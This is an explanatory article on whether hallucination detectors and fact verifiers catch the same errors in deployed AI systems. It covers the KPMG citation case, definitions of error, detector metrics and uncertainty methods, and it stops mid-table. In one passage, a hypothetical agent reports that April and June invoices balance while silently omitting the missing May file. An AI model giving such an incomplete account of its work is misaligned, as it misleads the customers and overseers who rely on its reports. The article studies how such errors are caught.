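# Hallucination detectors and false-claim detectors: whether they catch the same errors, and what they can assure about a deployed AI system

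## Why one system may have two detectors for wrong answers

A hallucination detector estimates whether an AI system's answer contains made-up material. A false-claim detector, usually called a fact verifier by researchers, estimates whether the statements in a text are true, normally by looking up evidence. Both exist because large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce wrong answers that sound as confident as right ones. A company that offers such a model to customers can run both detectors on every answer and withhold any answer that either one flags. How much trust the remaining answers deserve depends on what each detector measures and whether the two make mistakes on the same answers.

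A case from June 2026 illustrates the errors at stake. In October 2025 the consulting firm KPMG published a report on how businesses use AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps without a person approving each one. According to KPMG, the Swiss bank UBS used such agents in investment advice, risk management and compliance monitoring. UBS told the *Financial Times* that this was "factually incorrect". Swissinfo's *KPMG report contained AI hallucinations on benefits of . . . AI* reproduces the newspaper's story and includes similar objections from Swiss Federal Railways, Transport for London and the health service in Greater Manchester. KPMG removed the report from its websites while it investigated. Its statement did not say whether an AI had written the disputed passages.

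GPTZero, the company that found the errors, sells software for spotting AI-written text and faulty citations. Its *Chasing the Hallucinations* checked whether each source in the 45 citations of KPMG's report exists as cited, and whether it supports the passage that cites it. Twelve citations were too vague to trace. Among the other 33, the two results often differed. GPTZero accepted five citations as real, but only one of those led to a source that fully supported KPMG's text. It labelled sixteen as hallucinations, mostly for wrong titles and authors, but six of those led to a source that did support the text. One of the accepted five is a real trade-magazine article about UBS and Microsoft, which does not describe the agents KPMG wrote about. A program that checks only whether references exist would have passed it. Bad references and bad claims clearly need different checks, although these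 numbers are small and come from a company with a product to sell, and one of the failures may only be a footnote two paragraphs out of place.

A language model builds its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, then train it to give answers that people find helpful. Neither stage gives the model a way to look up a fact. Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev (2026) explain in *A practical risk framework for large language model use* that when a scientist asks for a reference, the model may therefore produce something that looks like a citation whether or not the work exists. Most current assistants can search the web, which helps, but a model can still misread a source it finds.

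Cleaner training text would not remove the problem. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) use "hallucination" for any confident, plausible falsehood. They proved, for a simplified setting, that after the first stage of training a model's hallucination rate will be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear once, we should expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. National capitals appear many times, and models seldom get them wrong. Later training could in principle teach a model to decline when it lacks the fact. But most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so developers who select for high scores also select for guessing. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's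 o4-mini scored slightly higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy even though it got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same work, includes an example that matters for detection. The researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. Someone who saw only one of these replies would have had little reason to doubt it, but comparing all three would have shown that at least two were wrong, without looking anything up.

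### Two research traditions

Fact verification is the older approach. It grew out of information retrieval, the field behind search engines, and out of work on fake news, much of it about text that people had written. Su, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models*, write a fact verifier as a function:

$$p_{\mathrm{FV}} = D_{\mathrm{FV}}(y, \mathcal{E})$$

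Here $y$ is the claim, $\mathcal{E}$ is the evidence (such as retrieved documents or database entries), and the result is an estimate of the probability that the claim is false. The formula doesn't include who made the claim, so a sentence gets the same score whether it comes from a politician or a chatbot.

Hallucination detection arose with language models, and its formula has more inputs:

$$p_{\mathrm{HD}} = D_{\mathrm{HD}}(y, x, \mathcal{F}_M, \mathcal{E})$$

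The new terms are $x$, the input that the model $M$ received, and $\mathcal{F}_M$, a set of measurements taken on the model as it wrote. These can be the probabilities it assigned to its own words, its activations (the numbers it computes internally while reading and writing), or the agreement among several answers to one question, as with the three birthdays. These methods can also use evidence, but Su and colleagues observe that most leave it out, since their main advantage is working without a search.

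Sharpton and colleagues warn that a model gives its user no reliable signal to tell accurate output from invention, which seems right for someone looking at one finished answer. Hallucination detectors use other signals, such as the spread of repeated answers or the model's activations. Kalai and colleagues point to earlier research in which activations carried information about whether an answer was correct. The quality of that information varies with the model and the kind of error, and has to be measured.

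The two fields had little to do with each other, mostly because of their test data. A standard test set for fact verification, such as FEVER, is a list of written claims with a label for each. It doesn't include any model's activations, so a detector that needs them can't be tested on it. Researchers have tried saving batches of labelled model answers, but these become outdated along with the models that wrote them, and they can't show how a detector would perform on the next model. The two groups therefore used different benchmarks and measures, published in different places, and left open whether either kind of detector made the other redundant. Su and colleagues had models answer questions afresh and ran both kinds of detector on the results. They report that each catches errors the other misses.

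The difference also determines who can use which detector. GPTZero had only KPMG's published text, so it could check the text only against outside sources. A company that runs its own model can check text this way and also read the model's activations. A company that uses another company's model over the internet often can't read the activations, but it can still ask the model the same question ten times and compare the answers.

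### What a "hallucination detector" may measure

Product names do not follow the academic division. GPTZero calls its citation checker Hallucination Check, but the tool does not examine the model that wrote the text. It searches the web and academic databases to confirm that a cited paper exists, according to a Fortune (2026) story on invented references in papers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. This is a check of factuality, meaning agreement with established facts about the world, but it covers only the reference and not the claim it is cited for.

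Other hallucination detectors measure uncertainty. The paper *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* singles out "confabulation", in which a model that lacks the needed knowledge gives arbitrary answers that change from one attempt to the next. Others measure faithfulness, which is how well an answer agrees with the documents that a user or operator supplied. Su and colleagues define hallucination detection to cover both unfaithful and factually incorrect content, but authors disagree about which of these should be called hallucination.

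The KPMG case shows how much the three can differ. One of KPMG's footnotes led to a press release from Greater Manchester about an AI tool for diagnosing lung cancer. Suppose a model receives that press release and, like KPMG, writes that the local health service uses AI agents to triage patients.

- A faithfulness detector compares the sentence with the press release, which mentions no such agents, and should flag it.
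- An uncertainty detector has the model write the passage several more times. If the agents turn up in every version, the sentence passes.
- A factuality detector searches the web. It may find nothing. It may also find KPMG's report and count that as support.

The last possibility is plausible. GPTZero found several trade publications and a major Czech newspaper repeating material from the report, and recorded ChatGPT and Gemini citing the report.

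A detector can also work correctly and still let a false claim through. If the supplied document is out of date, an answer faithful to it will be out of date too. A faithfulness detector is correct to pass that answer, because the model invented nothing, but the customer still reads something false.

### Misses, false alarms and scores

Most detectors give each answer a score. The operator chooses a threshold, and the system flags every answer that scores above it. A miss is an error that the detector passes. A false alarm is a sound answer that it flags. Take an invented deployment, an assistant that gives 10,000 answers a day, 500 of them false, with a detector that sorts them like this:

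| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| False answers | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Sound answers | 950 | 8,550 | 9,500 |
| All answers | 1,350 | 8,650 | 10,000 |

The detector misses 100 of the 500 false answers (20%) and wrongly flags 950 of the 9,500 sound ones (10%). Its precision, the share of flagged answers that are false, is 400 out of 1,350, or about 30%. An employee who reads the flagged answers will find that seven in ten are fine, because even a 10% false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when there are nineteen sound answers for every false one. Of the answers that pass, 100 in 8,650 (1.2%) are false, compared with 5% without a detector.

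Accuracy alone is close to useless here, because a program that never flags anything would score 95%, while this detector sorts 8,950 of the 10,000 answers correctly and scores 89.5%. GPTZero's statement in Fortune that Hallucination Check is more than 99% accurate is therefore hard to interpret. In its own article, GPTZero says more specifically that the tool catches 99 of 100 flawed citations, and that its false-alarm rate is "higher" because it flags any citation that it cannot verify online. GPTZero gives no figure for the false-alarm rate.

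Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. If the operator lowers it until the detector misses only 25 false answers and false alarms rise to 2,850, only 0.4% of the answers that pass are false, but precision drops to 14% and the system withholds nearly a third of the sound answers. Kalai and colleagues saw this tradeoff in practice when they had four leading models answer SimpleQA questions twice and withhold the answer if the two attempts disagreed. Every model gave fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones.

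The meaning of a published "hallucination rate" depends on its denominator. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, counts wrong answers as a share of the questions that a model did not get right. A model that declines nearly every question beyond its knowledge will therefore have a low rate, however little it knows. Claude Fable 5.2 is the most accurate model on the test, with 79% of questions right, but Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. A very small model, LFM3-1.7B, is close behind the leaders on that rate, at 8%.

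Because operators choose the threshold, researchers usually compare detectors by AUC ("area under the curve"), which does not depend on it. AUC is the chance that the detector scores a random false answer as more suspect than a random sound one. If two false answers score 0.9 and 0.6, and two sound ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the false answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. AUC does not account for how rare false answers are, so a detector with a high AUC can still have precision as poor as that of the detector in the table.

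A detector's miss rate also doesn't show which errors it misses. Suppose the operator of the invented assistant adds a second detector, of the other kind, that also misses 100 of the 500 false answers. It may miss the same 100 as the first detector and so catch nothing new, or it may miss 100 entirely different ones, in which case the two together flag every false answer. The detectors' miss rates, precision and AUC could be the same in both cases, so the operator can't tell from them how much to trust an answer that both detectors pass.

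## Deciding what counts as an error

The example assumes that the invented assistant gives 500 false answers a day. A real operator has to estimate that number by having people label a sample of answers, so every miss rate and false-alarm rate depends on what those people count as an error. Researchers disagree about whether to compare an answer with the material the model had to work from or with the facts. An answer can match the material and still be false, or be true without matching the material.

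### Support and truth

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a test set of errors in machine-written summaries, gives the example of a passage that states that water has a smell. A model summarising the passage writes that water is odorless. The sentence is true, but Bao and colleagues count it as a hallucination because it contradicts the passage.

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, a set of hallucination tests, describe the opposite case. A user asks about the latest Summer Olympics, and a model whose training data ends in September 2023 names Tokyo. That has been false since Paris held the Games in 2024. It still matches the training data, so Bang and colleagues do not count it as a hallucination. With one example for each of the other two combinations, the possibilities look like this:

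| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the model's source | An article reports that police charged a woman with murder, and the summary repeats it | A model trained up to September 2023 names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics |
| Not supported by the model's source | A passage states that water has a smell, and the summary calls water odorless | A model praises the novels at Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist |

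The source can be either a document in the prompt or the model's training data, and a sentence may be supported by one but not the other. Any large model's training data surely contains the statement that water is odorless, so that sentence is unsupported only with respect to the passage. Bang and colleagues therefore use two terms from older work on text generation. An intrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the input. An extrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the training data, and the input neither supports nor refutes it. The statement about odorless water is intrinsic by these definitions, and the Storyhouse example is extrinsic. Bao and colleagues use the same terms but define both in relation to the passage. Their intrinsic hallucinations contradict the passage, while their extrinsic ones add something that is neither supported by the passage nor factual. Two published rates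 of "extrinsic hallucination" may therefore measure different things.

A perfect detector of unsupported content flags the bottom row of the table, and a perfect detector of false claims flags the right-hand column, so they disagree about half of the table, including the Tokyo and odorless water examples. Suppose the invented assistant answers from a company's help pages. Of its 500 false answers, 60 repeat an outdated page, and of its 9,500 true answers, 300 include a correct fact that no page contains. A faithfulness detector that makes no mistakes would flag 740 answers, the other 440 false ones and those 300 true ones. An operator who wants to catch false answers would therefore count 60 misses and 300 false alarms. A better faithfulness detector would not change either number, but correcting the outdated page would remove the 60 misses.

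Actual detectors also have trouble separating the two questions. *Evaluating LLMs’ Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization* (Qi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested language models as judges, which are models prompted to assess another text. The researchers inserted short descriptions of people or places into correct summaries of news articles. For a story about a murder charge in Belfast, "a city of the United Kingdom" is true and "a city in America" is false, but neither description is in the article. The judge had to sort 1,336 summaries by whether they contained no hallucination, a true one or a false one, with about a third of the summaries in each group. GPT-4o scored 0.46 on F1, a measure that combines precision with the share of cases found, against 0.32 for random guessing. When it could retrieve evidence from the article and then from reference material,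 it scored 0.50.

The true additions caused most of the mistakes. Qi and colleagues read 30 of GPT-4o's mistakes and found that in 19 the model had passed the summary as free of hallucination because it relied on its own knowledge or assumed that the inserted detail was faithful. So a judge asked to check faithfulness was, at least some of the time, checking truth from memory. If an operator uses such a judge alongside a fact checker, the two detectors may be more alike than the operator expects. However, GPT-4o is long out of date, and the inserted phrases all had much the same grammatical form, unlike real errors. Qi and colleagues also assumed that the news articles were true, so their test has no summaries that are faithful but false.

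### Whether every falsehood is a hallucination

Bang and colleagues want to keep the word "hallucination" for the bottom row of the table. Hallucination can be judged by comparing a model's output with its prompt or training data, whereas judging factuality requires an outside authority, and people dispute who that is on some questions. The remedies also differ. Having a model decline to answer when its confidence is low reduces hallucination but gives it no new information, while letting it look things up means it gets more facts right, including recent ones. A developer who sees only a combined error rate can't tell which remedy to work on.

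The broader usage is at least as common. *Factuality of Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how it arose. In older research on tasks such as summarising, a hallucination was text that made no sense or was unfaithful to its source. But people often ask chatbots questions without supplying a source, and researchers extended the word to cover departures from reality. A 2023 survey by Zhang and colleagues counts as hallucination any output that conflicts with the user's input, the model's own earlier text or established world knowledge. Another 2023 survey, by Huang and colleagues, lists "factuality hallucination" beside "faithfulness hallucination". The Tokyo answer is a hallucination under both surveys' definitions.

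Wang and colleagues prefer to distinguish hallucination from factual error, noting that a model can be factually correct and still hallucinate by going off topic or adding unrequested detail. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) also adopts the narrower usage. Its experiments use both RAGTruth, in which people marked the hallucinated words in answers based on retrieved documents, and Bang and colleagues' tests of what a model produces from memory.

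The broad definition suits the person reading the answer. A customer who misses a deadline because of a wrong date is no better off if the date was in the training data. People can also apply the definition without knowing anything about the model, as GPTZero did when it checked KPMG's report. But it doesn't separate errors by cause, so an invented bookstore and an out-of-date claim about the Olympics go into the same total.

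The narrow definition seems awkward to rely on for safety, because an operator can't take "no hallucinations" to mean "no false claims". Bang and colleagues hold that content is not a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it. Training data from the web contains many popular myths, so a model that repeats one is not hallucinating in this sense, and a hallucination detector built on the definition would be right to let the myth through. Bang and colleagues accept this, and their terminology is consistent. They argue that TruthfulQA, a well-known set of questions that prompt models to repeat common misconceptions, tests factuality and that other researchers have been wrong to use it for hallucination.

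### Checking against training data that nobody can inspect

The narrow definition is also hard to apply. Developers seldom let outsiders inspect their training data, and there is far too much of it to read. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in, because the training data of the major models includes it. In one test, a language model writes 5,000 short questions from Wikipedia pages, such as who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951, and takes the answers from the same pages. A judge model then compares the tested model's replies with those answers. The researchers count a wrong reply as a hallucination, reasoning that the right answer was in the training data.

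In practice, this seems to be a factuality test with Wikipedia as the authority. If a model repeated a wrong date from another web page in its training data, the test would count it as a hallucination, though by Bang and colleagues' own definition it would not be one. They also report that their test ranks models in much the same order as SimpleQA, a benchmark designed to measure factuality. Wikipedia is also an incomplete stand-in for the training data. When Bang and colleagues had people check 500 claims from longer answers, 5% could be neither confirmed nor refuted from Wikipedia. The scoring rules treat such claims as hallucinations, though the training data may well have supported some of them.

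Another of their tests avoids the problem by asking about things that do not exist, such as an animal whose Latin name they made by recombining the names of real species. No training data can support a description of that animal, so they can count any description as a hallucination without seeing the data. On average across two sets of invented names, GPT-4o treated 42% as real and Meta's Llama-3.1-405B treated 7% as real. Both models date from 2024. The method works only for invented things, but most errors that customers encounter concern real ones.

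### How far experts agree

Bao and colleagues found that expert labellers disagreed a good deal even when they had the source document, which should make the job easier. However, the researchers had deliberately picked hard cases.

The summaries came from a public leaderboard maintained by Vectara, where several of the authors work. Ten language models from eight families had summarised the same short passages. Bao and colleagues compared the verdicts of five detectors on these summaries: two from Google, one from Vectara, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges. They kept passages for which the detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries, because they saw little point in paying people to find hallucinations that software can already find. After they removed garbled passages and some that required knowledge of European sports, 750 summaries of 75 passages remained.

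Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked the suspect words, with at least two people on each summary. They used three labels:

- Unwanted: a clear hallucination that is not benign. "Penguins cannot fly" becomes "No birds can fly".
- Benign: a clear hallucination that common sense, logic or world knowledge supports, so that a reader would accept it. "President Biden visited Japan today" becomes "Joe Biden was in Japan today", although the passage does not give a first name.
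- Questionable: a change that some people would call a hallucination and others would not. A train that was late by 2 hours 45 minutes becomes one that was late by almost 3 hours.

A summary with no marks was "consistent", and any other summary took the worst label among its parts. Bao and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Alpha was 0.749 for the consistent and unwanted classes alone, and 0.679 with benign as a third class. When they instead merged benign with consistent and made questionable the third class, it dropped to 0.582. The annotators worked alone at first and then discussed their differences, and agreement in the first round was sometimes as low as 0. The specialists mostly agreed on which summaries were clearly distorted and which were clean, but they differed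 widely on borderline cases.

The choice of labels also changed which models looked best. The table gives the share of summaries that contained a hallucination for four of the ten models, with each model's rank in brackets.

| Model | Unwanted only | Unwanted or questionable | Unwanted, questionable or benign |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 40.0% (1) | 53.3% (1) | 66.7% (2) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.0% (2) | 53.3% (1) | 61.3% (1) |
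| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.0% (3) | 61.3% (4) | 82.7% (7) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 56.0% (6) | 64.0% (5) | 69.3% (4) |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks joint third if harmless additions are not counted as errors and seventh if they are, because the worst fault in 21% of its summaries was benign. The models are old and the passages were unusually hard, so neither the rates nor the ranks describe current systems. But changing the definition of an error was enough to move a model four places, and it could also change the result when an operator compares two vendors today.

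Bao and colleagues then scored detectors on the same summaries, counting unwanted and questionable ones as errors and the rest as sound. They used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of errors caught and the share of sound summaries passed. Guessing scores 50%. The best detector, RAGAS, used GPT-4o to check each summary claim by claim and scored 62.3%. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 61.2% as a judge, GPT-4o with a simple prompt scored 56.2%, and Vectara's openly available detector scored 52.0%. For nine of the 13 detectors, more than 70% of the mistakes were summaries with unwanted hallucinations that the detector passed as consistent.

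Those scores would be higher on ordinary summaries. When five detectors split three to two, either three of them are right or two are, so their average accuracy on that summary is 60% or 40%, however good they are. On a four-to-one split it is 80% or 20%. RAGAS was not one of the five, so this limit does not apply to it, but it was still tested mostly on summaries hard enough that the others disagreed. In a hypothetical example, a detector might be right about 90% of the summaries on which others agree and 55% of those on which they disagree. If a fifth of all summaries are disputed, its accuracy is 83% overall, but it would be only 55% on a test made up entirely of disputed summaries. Bao and colleagues warn that their rankings of models and detectors hold only for the challenging samples.

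For someone running two detectors, the more important effect of selecting for disagreement is that it tends to exclude hallucinations that all five detectors miss. The detectors agree on those summaries, so they don't qualify as hard cases. Some will have got in anyway, because up to three of the ten summaries for each passage could be undisputed, but FaithBench is still close to useless for estimating how many errors all the detectors miss.

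Bao and colleagues' scoring also penalizes strict detectors. A detector that flags "Joe Biden" because the passage doesn't give his first name is correct about faithfulness, but the scoring counts the flag as a false alarm.

### Refusals, old facts, disputes and omissions

A bare refusal contains no false claim, but an assistant that refuses everything is useless. Bang and colleagues report refusals separately. On their short Wikipedia questions, Llama-3.1-405B hallucinated in 27% of the answers it gave, and GPT-4o in 45%. But Llama refused 57% of the questions and GPT-4o only 4%, so GPT-4o answered 53% of all the questions correctly and Llama 32%. Some replies only look like refusals. "That refund does not exist" is a claim and may be false, whereas "I have no information about that refund" is a refusal. Bang and colleagues make the same distinction, and count a reply that corrects the user's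 question as an answer.

Facts change, so a definition of error needs to specify a date. One of TruthfulQA's reference answers is that recreational cannabis is illegal in all Asian countries. As Bang and colleagues point out, Thailand decriminalised cannabis after the test came out and has since reversed that decision. For a while, a model with current information would have been marked wrong for a correct answer.

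Disputed claims raise a similar problem, because the reference answer may be wrong. Bang and colleagues examined TruthfulQA questions on which the usual scoring method had marked Llama-3.1-405B wrong. They concluded that the model could have been factually correct in more than 200 cases, about a quarter of the test. The scoring method, which compares the probabilities of fixed answers, was partly at fault, and so were blunt or inaccurate reference answers. For example, when asked who said "Sometimes a cigar is just a cigar", Llama models replied that people often attribute it to Freud, but that there is no solid evidence for this. That did not match the reference answer, which is that nobody knows. Bang and colleagues do not count a controversial statement as a hallucination if the training data contains evidence for it. This rule does not help an operator who wants to know whether the system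 is misleading customers. It seems better to ask whether the answer presents one side of an unresolved dispute as settled.

Omissions are the hardest case, because there is no sentence to flag. Suppose an agent has to reconcile the invoices for April, May and June, can't find the file for May, and reports that April and June balance. Both statements are true, and the files support them. A detector that checks the report claim by claim will find nothing wrong, and a detector that compares repeated attempts may get the same incomplete report each time. The customer may well conclude that the whole quarter is in order. Bang and colleagues' test of longer answers guards roughly against incompleteness with a score that rises with the number of supported claims, up to 32. This stops a model from doing well by writing very little, but a count of claims can't show that the report left out May. A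 labeller can do better by writing down what the report implies, here "I reconciled the quarter", and judging that as if the agent had written it. To do this, the labeller needs the agent's log as well as its report.

### A definition that an operator could use

The operator of the invented assistant could give the following instructions to the people labeling its answers. Labelers put truth first because customers act on what they read, and they record separately whether each claim is supported because this helps to locate the cause of an error. An operator who promises answers only from supplied documents, such as summaries of medical records, should also count unsupported claims as errors.

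> An answer is an error if, on the day the assistant gave it, it contained a false claim or left out something a reasonable customer would need in order not to be misled about their question.

1. For prices, products and policies, check the claim with the department responsible, even if a help page supports it. For everything else, use the list of reference sources that we agreed before labelling began.
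2. Record separately whether the help pages support each claim. Label a true claim without support "unsupported", which is not an error. Label a false claim that matches a help page "bad source", which is an error, and report the page.
3. Do not count a refusal as an error. Count refusals separately, and note when a help page contained the answer. Treat "there is no such policy" as a claim.
4. Where qualified people disagree, count the answer as an error if it presents one view as settled.
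5. If the customer asked for a task, treat the reply as claiming that the assistant did all of it, unless it states otherwise. Check this against the log.
6. Accept rounding and paraphrase unless they could change what the customer does.
7. Two people label each answer without seeing each other's labels, then discuss any difference. If they still disagree, or cannot establish whether a claim is true, label the answer "unresolved". Report the error rate twice, once with unresolved answers as errors and once with them as sound.

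## Detectors that measure the model's uncertainty

A labeller who follows these instructions may have to call the returns department to judge one answer. A detector that scores 10,000 answers a day can't do that, but it can always query the model. Uncertainty detectors measure how certain the model was of its answer, using either the probabilities it gave its words or the answers it gives when asked the same question again. They usually need no labelled examples. The approach works best in cases like the three birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai.

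### Word probabilities

Before it writes each token, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) compares two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model is likely to put a high probability on "footballer", because Messi appears often in its training text. After "John Smith is a", it may spread the probability over many professions, and the one it picks will probably be wrong.

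The simplest score averages the negative logarithms of the probabilities of the tokens in an answer:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $s_i$ is the $i$-th token of the answer, $s_{<i}$ is the tokens before it, and $N$ is the number of tokens. A higher score means a less probable answer. Dividing by $N$ keeps long answers from scoring high merely because they are long. Before division, a two-token answer with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5 scores 0.80, while a ten-token answer with a probability of 0.8 for each token scores 2.23. After division, the scores are 0.40 and 0.22, so the short answer is now the more suspect because one of its tokens has a probability of only 0.5.

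Length-normalised entropy extends this from one answer to all the answers that the model might have given. Entropy measures how widely probability is spread. It is zero when one outcome is certain, and it grows as more outcomes become likely. Nobody can list every possible answer, so the detector samples $M$ of them and averages their scores:

$$H(x) \approx -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{1}{N_m}\sum_{i=1}^{N_m}\log P\big(s_i^{(m)} \mid s_{<i}^{(m)}, x\big)$$

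Malinin and Gales (2020) introduced the division by length in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* to compare outputs of different lengths. It has worked reasonably well in practice, but it effectively assumes that a long answer is no more uncertain than a short one, and little theory supports that assumption.

Averaging over a sentence can also hide the model's uncertainty about a single detail. In "Adam Kalai was born on 3 July", most of the words are easy to predict and only the date is a guess, so the average understates the model's uncertainty about the date. Manakul and colleagues found that the probability of the least probable token in a sentence predicted errors better than the average did.

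These scores also require access to the model's probabilities, which some companies do not provide. When Manakul and colleagues scored GPT-3's sentences with the probabilities of a different model, LLaMA, the results were noticeably worse. Wording affects the scores too. If a model asked for the capital of France splits its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris", its token probabilities suggest uncertainty even though both wordings give the same answer.

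### Asking the same question again

SelfCheckGPT measures uncertainty without using probabilities. It has the model answer the same prompt 20 more times, with some randomness in the choice of words. A language model then judges whether each sample supports each sentence of the original answer. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and a sentence's score is its average over the 20 samples.

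Manakul and colleagues tested this on 238 passages that GPT-3 had written in the style of Wikipedia, mostly about people. Annotators found 73% of the 1,908 sentences at least partly inaccurate. The researchers scored each method by the area under the precision-recall curve, on which random guessing would get 73 out of 100, the share of inaccurate sentences. SelfCheckGPT scored 93, compared with 83 for average token probability and 88 for the least probable token. The researchers also replaced the 20 samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article. This barely changed the score for finding inaccurate sentences, but it raised the score from 53 to 65 on a harder task, finding serious errors in passages that were not entirely invented. GPT-3 seems to have made up so much, and so differently each time, that its own samples were nearly as useful as a reference text for the first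 task. Errors are much harder to detect in an assistant that is wrong 5% of the time.

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced at about the same time, deals with the problem of wording. It has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which a smaller language model decides.
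3. Add up the probabilities within each group, and compute the entropy over the groups.

Writing $p(c)$ for the probability of group $c$, the score is:

$$SE = -\sum_{c} p(c)\log p(c)$$

In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 if these count as three answers, and 0.33 if the two versions of Paris are grouped together. The grouping can introduce errors, though few in this study, where it agreed with the researchers' own labels on 93% to 96% of 300 answers.

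An operator without access to probabilities can use the share of samples in each group as $p(c)$. Suppose a customer asks the invented assistant how long they have to return a laptop, and the assistant replies "You have 30 days". The detector samples five more answers:

- "30 days."
- "You can return it within 30 days."
- "The return period is 30 days."
- "14 days."
- "You have 60 days to send it back."

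All five wordings differ, so an entropy over wordings would be at its maximum, $\log 5 = 1.61$. Grouped by meaning, the shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2:

$$SE = -(0.6\log 0.6 + 0.2\log 0.2 + 0.2\log 0.2) = 0.95$$

If four of the five answers had agreed, the semantic entropy would have been 0.50. SelfCheckGPT would give the assistant's reply a score of 0.4, because two of the five samples do not support it. Had the assistant replied "60 days", the SelfCheckGPT score would have been 0.8, but the semantic entropy would still have been 0.95. Semantic entropy measures the model's uncertainty about the question, regardless of which answer the customer gets.

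Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested the method on 30 combinations of models and tasks, with ten samples per question. Its average AUC was 0.79, against 0.69 for entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning. Estimating the entropy by counting samples worked about as well as using the model's probabilities. For longer texts, they split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into separate claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and measured the entropy of new answers to those questions. This helps with paragraphs but multiplies the computation required. Even ten short samples per question would require the invented assistant to write 100,000 extra answers a day.

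These results have not carried over well to every later test. When Su and colleagues tested the methods on answers from Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.31 to 0.55, depending on the model and question set, while the older length-normalised entropy reached 0.50 to 0.76. Implementations differ, so the comparison with 0.79 is rough.

### What the method assumes

All of these detectors assume, as Manakul and colleagues state, that a model's answers will agree across samples if it has learned a fact and vary if it has not. But a correct answer may also vary, for instance when the model gives a full date in one sample and only the year in another, which causes a false alarm. A false answer may also be the same in every sample, and the detector then misses it. If all five samples in the example had been "30 days", both scores would have been zero, even if the company had cut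 the period to 14 days the week before.

These detectors measure whether the model has settled on an answer, true or false, so it is misleading to say they measure what the model "knows". Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy only for confabulations, which are arbitrary errors. They say it does not help when a model is systematically wrong, for example because it learned a common misconception. They considered confabulations a principal category of error, partly because semantic entropy beat methods that could in theory detect other kinds as well. That is indirect evidence, and a more direct test would be to collect a model's errors and count how many it repeats when asked again.

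### Errors that a model repeats

In *The Detectability Gap* (September 2026), Pranav Darshan, Pranav A and colleagues put questions from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and PopQA to four models with seven or eight billion parameters. Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 write from left to right, while LLaDA and Dream are diffusion models, which fill in a masked answer over many steps. Each model answered each question three times, and the question counted as an error if none of the three answers contained the correct one. They called an error a "Ghost" if at least two of the three answers matched, and "Flickering" if all three differed. In one Ghost, LLaDA answered three times that Masahito Noto, a footballer, plays baseball. In one Flickering error, LLaDA was asked who composed "The Mission" and answered "various", James Horner and The Doors, when the composer was Ennio Morricone.

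They then scored every question by how much the three answers disagreed. For varying errors, the AUC was between 0.80 and 0.96 across the twelve combinations of model and question set. For repeated errors it was between 0.34 and 0.55, roughly what guessing would achieve. Values below 0.5 mean that repeated errors looked more trustworthy than the sound answers. This is less surprising given that a question counted as sound if even one of its three answers was right, so the sound group includes some questions to which the model gave differing answers.

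The gap between those ranges is partly circular. Darshan and colleagues sorted the errors by whether the answers agreed, then tested a detector that measures whether the answers agree. With three samples, an error on which all three differ gets the highest possible disagreement score, so the detector's AUC on these errors can fall short of 1 only to the extent that the answers to sound questions also all differ. The researchers acknowledge the circularity. They report an absolute correlation of 0.94 to 1.00 between the measure that defines the groups and the score they tested, and they treat the raw gap as a description of agreement-based detectors, not as independent evidence that repeated errors are harder to detect.

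So they kept the groups fixed and changed the detector. One alternative measured how far the three complete responses differed in their content words. Another converted each response into a vector that represents its meaning, and measured the distances between the vectors. Varying errors were still easier to detect in all twelve combinations, but the gaps were smaller:

| Detector | AUC gap between varying and repeated errors |
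|---|---:|
| Disagreement between short answers (partly circular) | 0.35 to 0.46 |
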